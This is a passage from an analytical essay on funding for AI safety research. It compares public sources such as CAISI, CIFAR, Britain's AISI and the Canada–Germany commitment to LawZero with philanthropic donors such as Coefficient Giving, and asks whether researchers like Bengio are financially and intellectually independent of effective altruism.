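| Only grants and contracts outside government, without the promise to LawZero | 5 | 39 | 12% |

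The last row includes CIFAR's 24 projects, the Report's contracts and Bengio's own grants, but not the money CAISI spends inside government or hasn't yet awarded. It understates governments' contribution if they have started to pay LawZero, but it is close to what researchers outside government could use in the summer of 2026, before the announcement in Montréal. Most of the money committed is public, but donors may have provided most of the money paid so far.

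The sums for Bengio's university research alone are much smaller. In 2025/26 his NSERC grant was worth about C$100,000 a year, the medal up to C$200,000 and the new CIFAR grant C$100,000. If his chair pays the average of the latest awards, the total was about C$514,000, or US$373,000. Open Philanthropy gave his group US$400,000 a year from 2017. Without adjusting for inflation, his university laboratory now gets almost as much from public grants as it got from Open Philanthropy then, and only the CIFAR grant requires him to work on safety.

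### What the donors and AISI spend

Coefficient Giving committed US$352 million to AI safety, security and training in August 2026 alone. That is slightly more than it committed in all of 2025 and about 60 percent more than the maximum Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. If every public commitment without a known period lasts five years, the public money in the table comes to about US$59 million a year, or US$15 million without LawZero. The larger figure is 17 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 and less than 6 percent of the US$1 billion or more it expects to commit in 2026.

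Other private donors are also giving more. Manifund estimates that they gave roughly US$150 million in 2025 and will give nearly US$800 million in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, accounts for US$60 million of the 2025 total and US$350 million of the 2026 total. The 2026 estimate for Longview simply doubles its giving in the first half of the year, so it could be quite inaccurate.

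AISI is the only public body in this field with a budget close to that scale. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million (about US$89 million) in 2025/26 and £60 million (about US$81 million) in each of the next four years. AISI would therefore spend more each year than all the public money in the table combined, even with LawZero counted at its maximum. DSIT intended the flat £60 million to maintain AISI's existing work, and warned that it might move money between years or cut programmes that performed poorly. The government closed DSIT nine months later.

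The government has since promised AISI an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026) and included the money in the Budget of 28 October (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). It is unclear how many years the increase covers. Spread over the four years of DSIT's plan, it would raise AISI's average budget to £90 million (US$121 million) a year. Even if AISI spent the whole increase in one year, its budget for that year would be about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

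Little of AISI's money reaches professors. AISI puts its grant funding at more than £15 million (about US$20 million), and much of the rest pays for its own researchers and tests. That spending has given the British government considerable in-house expertise. But an academic who wants to stay at a university and avoid private donors can get AISI money only through a grant or a part-time job.

### What independence from effective altruism would require

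The hope that public money has freed academics from donors close to effective altruism depends on four claims: that the money is public, that there is enough of it to matter, that it did not depend on earlier work by private donors, and that the people it pays come from outside the networks those donors built.

The amount and source of the money mainly affect financial independence. A researcher is financially independent of a donor if the work could continue after the donor left. Intellectual independence is more demanding. It requires that the researcher would hold much the same views and choose much the same problems if the donor had never existed, and it depends more on the history of the funding and the choice of people. Bengio could have one kind of independence without the other.

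### Taxpayers' money, with private partners

CAISI's budget, the Report's contracts and the C$300 million for LawZero all come from governments. Coefficient Giving has no vote on this funding, and none of it would be cancelled if Coefficient Giving closed. Public funding is also often easier to trace than private funding. DSIT had to publish notices of its contracts with Mila, whereas it is still unclear how much each of LawZero's first donors gave. A tenured professor can write a paper on AI risk without asking donors for anything, but the table omits the salaries of professors at public universities, so it understates what the state contributes to their independence.

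Governments increasingly share their projects with private partners. Private backers already support the Alignment Project and the UN Scientific Panel. In the October package, the British government promised £100 million for a public laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. Even so, the laboratory will rely on two companies whose models another public body, AISI, is supposed to test.

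However, none of these partners is mainly an effective altruist donor. The partnerships raise real questions about companies' influence but do little to support the idea that effective altruism controls public research. The money governments have promised for the arrangements in the table is public, but it is uncertain how much of it they will pay.

### Enough for one laboratory

Coefficient Giving recently approved US$160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and calls this its largest AI safety grant to date. The US$218 million that LawZero may receive is about a third larger. If Canada and Germany pay in full, LawZero could lose all its private donors and still hire researchers and rent computing power. Losing those donors would barely affect Bengio's university laboratory.

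Smaller sums can matter as well, because a researcher who has another way to pay the next postdoc can turn down a donor's money, however large the donor's total budget. CIFAR's C$100,000 grants cover a postdoc for a year, and a research chair covers one for five.

Across the field, though, public money is far too scarce to give most researchers that choice. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than US$70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit lab that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. That is about US$35 million a year, nearly nine times the yearly value of the CAISI Research Program, which is supposed to serve researchers throughout Canada.

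The donors also decide faster. Coefficient Giving approved US$10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who made his career at the University of Toronto, set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after the first conversation, whereas CIFAR's first safety competition took about five months. The grant is worth more than three times what CIFAR had awarded to all 24 of its safety projects by March 2026.

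Fast grantmaking has drawbacks. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and auditors would ask awkward questions of a public agency that gave away millions so quickly. But a researcher with a good idea and no money will still be tempted to ask the donors first. Bengio has enough public money to be financially independent of effective altruism, but the field as a whole does not, and at current rates of growth the gap between public and philanthropic funding is widening.

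### Donors came first at LawZero

The Canadian state funded neural network research long before effective altruism existed, and governments called the Bletchley Park summit. CIFAR then built its safety programme largely from professors who already held public chairs. It would also be hard to argue that Coefficient Giving helped make a study of Nigerian Pidgin possible.

LawZero is a much weaker case. In February 2026 it was eight months old and still relied on private donations, but the Government of Canada already listed it among the "leading research organizations" with which Canada and Germany might cooperate. Much of this recognition was due to Bengio's reputation, but donors had paid for the staff and early research that made LawZero more than a proposal.

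Coefficient Giving now has a deliberate policy of encouraging organisations to expand early, so that they can use larger sums well when they arrive. It also sees it as part of its job to help create organisations that it thinks should exist but don't. It has money from future philanthropists in mind, but a minister with C$150 million to spend also needs an organisation that is ready to receive it.

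This sequence is not sinister. The Rockefeller Foundation funded molecular biology in the 1930s, well before governments spent heavily on it, and nobody now thinks of molecular biologists as beholden to the foundation. Private donors can take risks that a ministry cannot easily defend, and the ministry can wait to see what works.

At LawZero, however, the ministries made the largest public commitment in the table without waiting for a working product or holding an open competition. Private donors' decisions in 2025 therefore had an unusually large effect on what governments could choose in 2026. A rival laboratory with a different idea and no early donor would have had no staff to show a minister. None of this shows that the donors chose badly or controlled the governments' decision.

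### A small pool of people

Bengio held an Open Philanthropy grant from 2017, so it is not literally true that publicly backed researchers come from outside donor-funded networks. A fairer test is whether the people governments rely on could have built their careers without such donors.

Bengio was famous before the grant, and both co-directors of the CAISI Research Program hold federally funded chairs. The UN Scientific Panel drew its members from a worldwide call. Of the 35 people who wrote or helped plan the 2026 edition of the Report, 14 worked at universities.

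But another 13 worked at non-profits or think tanks, some of which depend heavily on donors. One of these organisations, Epoch AI, tracks progress in AI. Coefficient Giving is renewing its support for Epoch with US$68 million over three years, more than double what it gave in the previous four. Without private donors, the Report's Chair would have had fewer such specialists to choose from. A writer from Epoch may still disagree with Coefficient Giving about a great deal, and Epoch's data are useful to people of all opinions.

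People also move from public bodies to donor-funded ones. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was previously AISI's chief scientist. His US$160 million grant is about twice the annual budget that DSIT had planned for all of AISI. A government can hire an excellent scientist and give him a team and early access to companies' models, which helps prepare him for a larger project that a donor pays for.

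Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is right, governments and donors will keep recruiting from the same small group, and researchers with public salaries will know their next job may well depend on a donor. This could make them reluctant to criticise effective altruism even if they have never taken money from it. But the shortage also gives them some bargaining power, because a good researcher who falls out with one funder should be able to find another.

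That other funder is less and less likely to be an effective altruist. By Manifund's estimates, the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and will give US$250 million in 2026, more than four times the annual public money in the table. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, runs the team that makes its safety grants. An academic who wanted to avoid effective altruism could apply there, but would then depend on a foundation whose wealth rises with OpenAI's.
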